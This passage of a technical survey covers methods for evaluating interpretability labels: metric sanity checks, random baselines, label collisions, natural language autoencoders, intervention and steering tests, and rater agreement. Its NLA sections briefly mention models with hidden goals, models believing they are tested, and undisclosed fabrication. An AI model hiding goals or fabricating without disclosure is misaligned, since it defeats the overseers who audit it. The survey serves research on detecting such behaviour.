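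The researchers turned this idea into two sanity checks for measures. Each starts with a correct label and a mark on every input that fits it. The missing-labels test removes each mark with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds marks to random inputs until the number of marks has about doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change.

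They applied the checks to 18 measures, using real neurons from vision and language models and simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A measure passed if, in every test, its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. The table shows how often the scores of some measures fell for the real neurons. AUPRC, in the last row, is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Measure | Fell with marks missing | Fell with extra marks | Result |
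|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | Fail |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random excerpts | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Pearson correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
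| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |

Cosine similarity also passed, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

Most of the failures happen because neurons and features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on one text in a thousand and its label marks exactly those texts. If the number of marked texts then doubles, the extra marks fall on only about 0.1% of the silent texts, so balanced accuracy drops from 1 to 0.9995. But F1 drops from 1 to 0.67, because half of the marks are now wrong.

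This matters for the cheaper scores for SAE features, since detection scoring is commonly summarized with balanced accuracy, and surprisal and embedding scoring use AUROC. Testing on equal numbers of activating and random texts doesn't help, because balanced accuracy already treats the two groups separately. Switching to F1 on the same texts doesn't help either, because any measure can only count the false positives that are in the sample. In the first row of the "stop" table, precision and recall are both 1, so F1 is also 1.

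Pearson correlation shows the same thing, since it passes on a uniform sample but fails on the top-and-random mix. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why labels with very high scores from Bills and colleagues had low F1 in the audit.

Spearman correlation fails because nearly all inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the label, and these inputs dominate the ranking. This problem may not apply to the Spearman score used by Dugan and colleagues, because their documents come from across the range of activation strengths.

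The researchers also tested the measures on neurons whose meaning they knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every neuron against every candidate label and checked how well each measure ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0, Pearson correlation averaged 0.88 on a uniform sample and 0.66 on the top-and-random mix. Spearman correlation averaged 0.09.

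Their analysis also applies to some tests that aren't written as formulas. When people judge whether a label fits a neuron's strongest examples, they measure only recall, so an overly broad label like "animal" would pass. When a model generates new examples from the label, the test favours narrow labels, because the generated examples cover only part of what activates the neuron. Huang and colleagues avoided this bias by also searching real text for activations.

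Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement for a measure, because the marks in the tests come from known answers. In practice, the marks come from a scorer that makes mistakes.

### Scores for random models and random features

Another way to test a score is to apply it where there should be little to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on normal Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on several random versions that had learned nothing. One version replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Another was the model before its first training step.

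The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels and score them, mostly by fuzzing. Scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and differed more for small models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word produced a different input every time. These scores were close to chance, which shows that the scorer wasn't approving everything.

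Features from a random model can score highly because the model still responds to the same word in a consistent way. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on that word, and a labeller can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Features from the random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract things.

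In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and restricted the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with one of these parts fixed at random values, or with the directions forced to stay close to their random starting points. They then labelled 200 features from each SAE and scored each label by detection on 50 activating and 50 random texts.

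The SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting points scored about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. However, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so a direction of length 1 could have a learned component of up to 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is large enough to hold a good deal of learned information.

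Fixing the encoder at random values is a harsher test of labels, because labels describe when a feature fires. Only about 30% of the features then scored above 0.7. The score therefore fell when the firing patterns were random, but it hardly changed with constraints on the directions, which a label about inputs doesn't describe. The 50 random texts also made it easy for broad labels to pass, as in the first row of the "stop" table.

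Both experiments undermine the inference from "this label predicts the feature well" to "the model learned to use this feature". If features from trained and random models have the same distribution of scores, a score of 0.9 is equally likely from either, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that the feature reflects learning. The experiments don't show that any particular label is false, since a label such as "the word 'cat'" can be perfectly accurate for a feature of a random model.

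Korznikov and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that SAE features are the units the model itself uses. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features that fired at very different rates, then trained four types of SAE on them. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and nearly all of those were the ones that fired most often. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, either. Both groups want researchers to report random baselines with their scores to show how much of a score requires learning.

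### When many features share a label

A sound score still leaves the problem of label collision. McCann calls the features that share a label a collision cluster, and measures how much a set of labels reveals about identity. Suppose there are N features and n_a of them have the label *a*. Picking out one feature from all N takes log₂ N bits, or that many yes-or-no questions if each one halves the options. After reading the label, a reader still has to choose among n_a features. The average remaining uncertainty is

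H(F | A) = Σ (n_a / N) × log₂ n_a,

and the information that the labels provide is

I(F; A) = log₂ N − H(F | A).

For example, suppose two of four features are labelled "plural nouns" and the other two have unique labels. Identifying a feature without its label takes 2 bits. Half of the time the label leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits and the labels provide 1.5 bits.

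McCann's 722 expert-labelled features came from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. They had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provided 6.65 of them, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

The 101 "plural nouns" features account for 0.93 of the 2.85 bits. They sit at 18 locations in the two models, so a reader who knows both the label and the location still has to choose among about six features on average. Giving a feature's location and index number removes the ambiguity. Collision is mainly a problem when a paper or an audit refers to a feature by its label alone, or when a researcher searches a dictionary for a label and stops at the first match.

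The 82.1% figure probably reflects this collection more than SAE features in general. The 15 most common labels cover 326 of the 722 features, or 45%, and all of them concern singular and plural, animate and inanimate, or words such as "he" and "she". A collection with so many features for the same few grammatical ideas will have many repeated labels. McCann also lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, which makes 747 rather than 722, and the one duplicate mentioned doesn't explain the difference.

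Matching labels as exact strings can also bias the figure downwards. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels, although most readers would take them to mean much the same thing. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out the notes that experts attached to 70 of the features. Some of these notes distinguish features that share a label, such as one that fires in algebra and another that fires in scientific writing.

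McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as experts' labels, because machine labellers see fewer examples and have less time, but did not measure this. If only exact matches count as collisions, machine-written labels could collide more or less often than experts' labels. Three-quarters of the experts' labels had three words or fewer, while machines often write whole phrases, which are less likely to match word for word even when they mean the same thing.

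### Scoring a label against neighbouring features

Detection scoring can't find collisions, because it tests one feature at a time. If two features fire on the same test texts and have the same label, they must get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature with its neighbours:

1. Find the *k* features that overlap most with feature *f*. The overlap is the number of texts on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
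2. For each neighbour *g*, draw pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates *f* but not *g*, and the other activates *g* but not *f*.
3. Give the scorer the label of *f* and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
4. Count the share of pairs in which the text that activates *f* gets the higher probability, and average over the neighbours.

Suppose *f* fires on plural nouns in algebra and *g* on plural nouns in news reports. Both texts in a pair fit the label "plural nouns", so the scorer can only guess, and the label should score about 0.5. The more specific label "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. The test uses the neighbours as hard negatives.

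With eight neighbours and four pairs each, the scorer judges 32 pairs per feature. McCann has not reported any results from the method. As defined, it gives no credit for ties, so a scorer that rates both texts as equally likely would get 0 instead of 0.5. The score also depends on which neighbours are chosen. If two features fire on exactly the same texts, there are no pairs to draw, and no description of their inputs could distinguish them.

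McCann also suggests a correction that takes less computation, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. A "plural nouns" label with a detection score of 0.95 would drop to 0.009. This penalizes an accurate label heavily when the model has many similar features, which may be a fact about the model rather than a flaw in the label. A labeller could also avoid the penalty by adding any unusual word, even an uninformative one.

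### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can have the opposite problem, because their descriptions may identify the right internal state but contain false claims about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. An NLA describes a model's whole activation at one token, whereas a feature label describes what many texts have in common.

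It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a short English text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for bringing ĥ close to *h*. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared distance from h to ĥ) / (mean squared distance from h to the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The NLAs for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic reports that the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves.

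Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score can't show that a description is true, because it measures only how close the reconstructed activation is to the original. Their hypothetical example is a description with two parts. The first names apologetic words, such as "sorry", that activate the state, and the second interprets the state as a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the state, in which case deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed activation, so a false claim can score as well as a true one.

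Experiments support this conceptual argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor of one released natural language autoencoder would place the right description closer to an activation than a wrong one. It did so in all 320 comparisons with descriptions taken from other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with descriptions that differed from the right one by a single false claim. The second result comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is compatible with chance.

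The rivals with one false claim are hard negatives for descriptions, and NLA training never includes any. It compares each reconstruction only with its own target, so a description never has to rule out an alternative. The experiment treats the verbalizer's own text as the true description, which is a weakness because such texts often contain false claims. It also covers only claims about the conversation, which a person could check by reading it. Claims about what the model intends are harder to check and matter more for safety.

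*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports a more drastic experiment. Before their main training, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn to write from descriptions that Claude produces by reading the text. The researchers instead asked Claude for false descriptions, trained an NLA on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, and had another Claude model judge the NLA's claims about 1,000 texts.

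| Starting descriptions | FVE after training | Claims about the text judged true, before main training | After main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one NLA's descriptions contained almost nothing true. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67, so that paragraph seems to contain most of the information the reconstructor uses.

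The low rates of true claims reflect a small model and a small training set. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28% about specific entities and 24% about details. That NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than the one for Qwen, whose claims were true much less often, so comparing FVEs does not show which NLA's claims to trust.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. In one case, a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and used the difference to steer the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the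 word identifies a state that affects the output, but reply that independent checks are hardest to find for the things NLAs are meant to catch, such as hidden goals. If an NLA describes a model as believing it is being tested, experiments can show that some state differs between tests and normal use. However, that state could reflect artificial-sounding prompts instead of a belief.

Newer versions of the method try to reduce false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reward a description for how well it predicts the range of activations compatible with it, and report that this limits the growth of false claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduce false claims by extending NLAs, with changes that include reading several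 layers and positions at once. They test NLAs on auditing tasks, such as detecting when a model fabricates something without saying so, and find that long training can worsen performance on some of them.

Šekrst and Geld suggest separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that covers what the state does, and reporting each on its own. They also suggest editing the second part to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is not evidence for that part.

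The same check works for feature labels. Suppose a feature's label is "apologetic words, used when the model wants to soften bad news". A scorer can predict the activations from "apologetic words" alone, so the label may get a high score whether or not the rest is true. Deleting the claim about what the model wants and scoring the label again would show whether the score depended on that claim.

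## Testing what a labelled feature does to the model's output

To test a claim such as "this feature makes the model soften bad news", a researcher has to change the feature's activation and see what happens to the output. Predicting the feature's activations cannot show whether it has that effect.

Testing a feature's effect on the output distinguishes information the model uses from information it only encodes. A model encodes information if a researcher can read it off the activations, and uses it if the output depends on it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose two coordinates of a model's internal state always have the same value, and the output equals the second one. On ordinary text, the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but adding 1 to it alone does not change the output. More text would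 not reveal this, because the two coordinates never differ until someone edits one of them. The paper also proves a more general result, that activation data alone usually cannot determine the effect of an edit that moves the model's state in a direction ordinary text never does.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses what its neurons' labels describe. Their method, the interchange intervention, copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. They explain it with the prompt "The year after Y is" and a neuron labelled "years":

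1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", which it normally completes with 2024.
3. During this second run, replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
4. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the label is wrong about the neuron's role in this task.

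The model has to solve the task perfectly without any intervention, since its own mistakes would otherwise confuse the result.

The experiments used tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. Single neurons rarely matter much, so the researchers swapped many at once and counted how often the answer changed as predicted across 256 pairs of prompts. They chose the neurons by the score of a label naming the relevant concept, by how closely each neuron's activity tracked the concept's words, or at random.

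On most tasks, neurons with high-scoring labels did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by their activity. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The activations therefore contained information about which neurons mattered that the labels lacked. The comparison somewhat favours choosing by activity, because that method used the test prompts themselves.

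Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This may be because a single neuron is too small a unit to have that effect. A failed test is only partial evidence against a label, because the neuron could matter in a task that nobody tried.

### Writing labels from the output

A labeller can look at a feature's effects instead of the text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first uses the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score for every possible next token. Applying it to the feature's direction *d* gives

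w = W_U · LayerNorm(d),

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The labeller sees the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text. The second method sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, and gives the labeller the tokens whose scores change most.

To test each label, the researchers had the model continue openings such as "I think" with the labelled feature turned up, then repeated this with each of two random features. A judge model read the label and picked the set of continuations that best matched it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

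Labels written from activating text were better at predicting inputs, while labels written from outputs usually did better on this second test, by up to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. Even so, the judge picked the right set only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream (the running state that passes from layer to layer) and 45% to 50% of the time for features in the MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this test as fairly noisy.

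In a manual comparison of input and output labels for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, using labels that had passed both tests, the two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, one label completed or generalised the other. For example, one feature's input label was about political events and milestones, while its output label was about days, weeks and months.

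Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. The researchers used them to write prompts for features that had seemed dead because they never fired on the original corpus. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. A single token after the start-of-text marker was usually enough.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues turn the test of effects into a score for each label. For each prompt *x*, they sample one normal continuation *g* and one continuation *i* with the feature turned up. A base model then reads each continuation, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and gives a probability for the label *z* as the next words. The score is

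S = average over prompts of [ log p(z | i) − log p(z | g) ].

If the intervention raises the label's probability from 1% to 3%, that prompt contributes log 3, or about 1.1. A label unrelated to the effect should score about zero.

The scores are comparable only if the interventions are equally strong. A researcher who turns a feature up far enough may make the model repeat one word, and a label naming that word would then score very well. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention, *p*, and with it, *q*:

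strength = average over prompts of Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) ).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, each with a probability of 50%. Shifting the probabilities to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of 0.22, while 99% and 1% gives 1.61. The researchers adjust the size of each intervention until its divergence is within about 10% of a common target.

Setting every feature to the same activation would not make the interventions equally strong. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that doubling the length of a feature's direction vector and halving its activation leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged, so an activation of 5 can be a stronger intervention in one SAE than in another.

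Paulo and colleagues applied the score to Gemma 2 9B, with labels written from the tokens that each intervention promoted. Real SAE features scored higher than features of a random SAE, and correct labels scored higher than shuffled ones. One feature made the model write words associated with reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. However, the intervention scores were for labels written from outputs and the fuzzing scores were for labels written from inputs, so the correlation does not show that a label with a high fuzzing score is usually wrong about effects.

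The continuations were at most eight tokens long, so a high score is evidence about immediate word choice. It is only weak evidence for a label such as "deception", which describes behaviour that may take a whole conversation to appear.

### Controls for an intervention

An SAE reconstructs an activation *h* only approximately, leaving an error *e*:

h = b + Dz + e

Here *z* lists the feature activations and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. If a researcher changes *z* to *z′* and inserts the SAE's output, b + Dz′, into the model, the edit also deletes *e*. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error in place:

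h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Suppose one coordinate of *h* is 10, the SAE reconstructs it as 9, and the feature contributes 2 to that reconstruction. Switching the feature off and inserting the SAE's output gives 7, a drop of 3, of which the feature accounts for only 2. The formula above gives 8, and it correctly returns 10 when no feature is changed.

Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction can disturb its output, so a researcher also needs to make edits of the same size with other features for comparison. Otherwise, a change in the output could come from the size of the edit and have little to do with what the label describes. Large edits can also put the model in a state that no real text would produce. Using activation values that the feature reaches on real text reduces this risk.

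Another check is to measure effects that the label does not predict. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which O'Brien and colleagues (2024) amplified refusal features by a constant amount and found a trade-off between the intended effect and the model's usefulness on harmless tasks. The intended effect supports the label "refusal" as a description of what amplification does, but the loss of usefulness shows that the description is incomplete. Neither result establishes that the model's ordinary refusals depend on the amplified features.

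### When interventions give the wrong answer

An intervention can produce the predicted output through a route the model does not normally use, as in the earlier example with three coordinates. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a direction that misleads in this way as the sum of two parts. The ignored part differs between inputs A and B but has no effect on later computation in the model. The dormant part could change the output but has the same value for both inputs.

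Testing the two parts separately exposes the problem, because copying along either one alone has no effect. The model does not use the ignored part, and A and B have the same value along the dormant part. If the model really uses a direction, copying along it should still have an effect after the researcher removes the ignored part.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where a language model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They searched for a direction with the desired effect and found one in an MLP layer. The direction appeared to carry the names' positions, but earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers, because the matrix applied to the neurons' activations discards many directions.

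They found directions by searching for an effect on the model's output, which SAE training does not do. But a researcher who tries thousands of SAE features and keeps the ones that steer best is also selecting for an effect, so the same check is worthwhile.

Ablating a feature, or switching it off, can lead to the opposite mistake. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when a researcher ablates another component. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the output and its backup contributes 1 minus whatever the feature contributes. The output is 1 + 0 with the feature on and 0 + 1 with it off, so ablation changes nothing, even though the feature normally produces all of the output. An ablation with no effect therefore does not prove that a label is wrong about the feature's role. Ablating the feature and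 its backup together would reveal the role, if the researcher knows where the backup is.

### Interpretability scores and steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its internal state. Researchers often choose features for steering because their labels look clear. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs whose labels have better interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. The interpretability score came from a form of detection scoring. The steering score, which ran from 0 to 2, combined a judge's ratings of whether the output expressed the labelled concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

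The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two scores was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the SAE with the better interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among the least sparse.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, but τ fell to 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22). They chose the best-performing subset of features for each SAE, which probably inflates the improvement in steering.

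The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it does not show how often individual labels are wrong about effects. A steering score may be low because the feature has little effect, because the intervention damages the text, or because the label correctly describes the feature's inputs but not its effect. Still, the results give little reason to rely on label scores when choosing an SAE to control a model.

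### Predicting effects from weights and gradients

Running the model with each feature turned up takes a lot of compute when the dictionary is large. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead infer a feature's likely function from the model's weights. They compare the feature's SAE encoder direction with the model's token embeddings to find which input tokens should activate the feature, and its decoder direction with the unembedding matrix to find which output tokens it should promote.

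The researchers counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and a few tokens dominated the scores. When they tested the tokens each feature promotes, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last. When they tested the tokens each feature responds to, the share in Llama was higher in the early layers than in the late ones. A label written from promoted tokens is therefore likely to be uninformative about an early Llama feature, even one that responds very reliably to a particular word. The exact shares depend on cut-offs the researchers set by inspecting features.

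The output predictions were checked by ablation. Each semantic feature was paired with a non-semantic one from the same layer that had a direction of the same length and fired at the same position. Removing the semantic feature changed the predicted token's score more than removing its partner did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners. The test used the prompt that activated each feature most, so typical effects may be smaller.

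Weights can also reveal functions that no list of words describes. Some features mainly affect attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. When Liu and Deng removed features that their method had linked to attention, the predicted attention patterns changed far more than when they removed matched features. A labeller given only text or promoted tokens has no direct evidence of this role.

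Guo and colleagues use gradients, which give the output's sensitivity to small changes in the model's state. If an intervention changes the state *H* by Δ(H), and F(H) is the output of interest, the predicted effect is

α = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H).

Computing the gradients takes one backward pass per prompt. Across four models, the gradient-based predictions got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, while predictions from a regression of the output on the feature's activation got it right in only 17% to 35%. The gap is partly due to the regression having used only the last token. It predicted zero for features that fired only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

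In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Gradients are reliable only for fairly small changes. When the researchers steered each feature by an amount based on its highest observed activation, the predicted direction was still nearly always right. At five times that amount, most predictions were off by more than half. Testing strong steering therefore still requires running the model at the intended strength.

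## Measuring agreement with human judges

Researchers usually ask people whether a cluster name fits, since it has no activation to predict or direction to steer with. Human judgement also matters for feature labels, because a scorer's predictions depend on how it interprets the label, and people are the reference for what the words mean.

### Rating, choosing and sorting

The quickest method is to show judges a label beside some members of the category and ask them to rate the fit. The ratings depend on how generous the judges are, and a label that is far too broad can fit every example. Asking judges to choose between two labels for the same examples avoids the effect of generosity, but the label they choose can still be bad if both are.

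Sorting tasks, in which judges get the label and a mixture of items and decide which items fit, come closer to treating the label as a rule. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a strict version, in which annotators read a label and two texts with similar meanings and picked the one more likely to activate the feature. The similar text is a hard negative, so a broad label doesn't help annotators choose. Labels written by the paper's own method scored an average of 43.67 out of 50, where guessing would score about 25.

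| Judges' task | What a good result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a label beside members of the category | The label fits those members | The label is too broad |
| Choose between two labels | One label is better than the other | Both labels are wrong |
| Sort members from random items | The label separates the category from unrelated material | The label also fits similar categories |
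| Sort members from similar non-members | The label captures what is distinctive | How often the label fails on ordinary material |

### Who judges, and what they see first

Almost any careful reader can judge a label such as "plural nouns", but judging a label about failures in multi-agent debate requires knowledge of the subject. The people who know a labelling method best are often its inventors, who want it to succeed. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with SAE experience rated labels without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. *SAEExplainer* hid which method had written each label.

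Judges also need enough context. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, checked 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled as harmful. They agreed with Bluesky on 90.9% of standalone posts but only 71.5% of replies, which they read without seeing what each was replying to. Bluesky's moderators may have seen the whole conversation, so missing context, rather than wrong labels, probably explains some of the gap.

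Order also matters, because a judge who reads the label first may look for whatever fits it and overlook the rest, an effect called anchoring. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a study in which participants were asked to work out for themselves what a neuron responds to, using five images that activated it strongly. Participants took 25 minutes on average to complete two neurons, and the researchers limited the study to those two.

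Judges work much faster when they can see the machine's label. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (Islam, 2026), two experts judged whether themes assigned by a model matched 1,000 social media posts about veganism. They accepted GPT-4o's theme for 78.4% of the posts from X and 89.8% of those from Bluesky. The experts might still have chosen different themes unprompted. Some themes overlapped, so a post could have more than one acceptable answer.

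### Agreement beyond chance

Judges who both say no to nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they answer at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two judges agreed, and p_e is the share expected if each judge kept its own rates of yes and no answers but gave them independently of the other.

Suppose two judges decide whether a label fits each of 200 items:

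| | Judge B: yes | Judge B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: yes | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Judge A: no | 10 | 165 | 175 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

They agree on 180 items, so p_o is 0.90. Each judge says yes to 12.5% of the items. By chance, both would say yes 1.6% of the time (0.125²) and no 76.6% of the time (0.875²), so p_e is about 0.78. This gives

κ = (0.90 − 0.78125) / (1 − 0.78125) ≈ 0.54.

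The judges achieved just over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Most of the 90% raw agreement comes from items that neither judge thought the label fitted. Of the 35 items that at least one judge accepted, both accepted only 15.

The same raw agreement can give very different kappas. When two members of Singh's team judged whether 2,000 posts were safe, they agreed on 91.35% and kappa was 0.802, because the sample had a more even mix of safe and unsafe posts. The raters in *From Input to Output* sorted features into three types by how their inputs relate to their effects. They agreed on only 70%, yet kappa was 0.576, slightly higher than in the example with 90% agreement. Readers therefore need more than the percentage to interpret agreement between raters.

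Cohen's kappa is for two judges who rate the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also handles more than two judges, missing answers and ordered scales. It compares disagreements:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

On a five-point scale, the ordinal version of alpha treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. For the 200 items above, alpha is also about 0.54. Weighted versions of kappa work for two judges using an ordered scale, and Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two judges.

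None of these measures shows that the judges are right. Two people who misunderstand a label in the same way will have a high kappa.

### How many labels to check

Suppose judges check 60 randomly chosen labels and find no errors. If a share *p* of all the labels are wrong, the probability of drawing 60 correct ones is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If judges find no errors in a sample of 60 labels, the error rate in the whole set could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 labels without an error. The calculation assumes that the judges catch every wrong label. If they catch only half, the limit for 60 labels rises to nearly 10%.

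When judges find errors, the margin of error on the estimated error rate shrinks slowly as the sample grows. For an observed error rate of 10%, the margin is about 6 percentage points with 100 labels and 3 points with 400.

The sample size is the number of labels, not the number of ratings. If three judges each rate the same 60 labels, their 180 ratings reduce the effect of individual mistakes but provide no information about labels outside the 60.

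### A crowdsourced study beyond top activations

Ratings of a neuron's strongest examples measure only recall. A fuller test is to measure how well the neuron's activations correlate with the presence of the labelled concept across a whole dataset, but asking three crowd workers about each of 50,000 images costs about $600 per label. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes a way to estimate this correlation from far fewer answers.

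One saving comes from choosing the images well. If the label is "lizard", a small random sample may contain no lizards. The correlation is an average over images of ā(x) × c̄(x), where ā is the neuron's activation and c̄ the presence of the concept, both standardised. Images with a large product, positive or negative, affect the result most, so the ideal sampling probability is

q*(x) ∝ |ā(x) × c̄(x)|.

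Because c̄ is unknown until people have looked at the images, the researchers estimate it with SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image. They combine the resulting probabilities with uniform sampling, at weights of 80% and 20%, so that every image has some chance of selection even where SigLIP is wrong. They then weight each answer by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the image's probability under uniform sampling and q(x) is its actual probability. An image that is ten times as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much, which prevents the oversampling from biasing the estimate.

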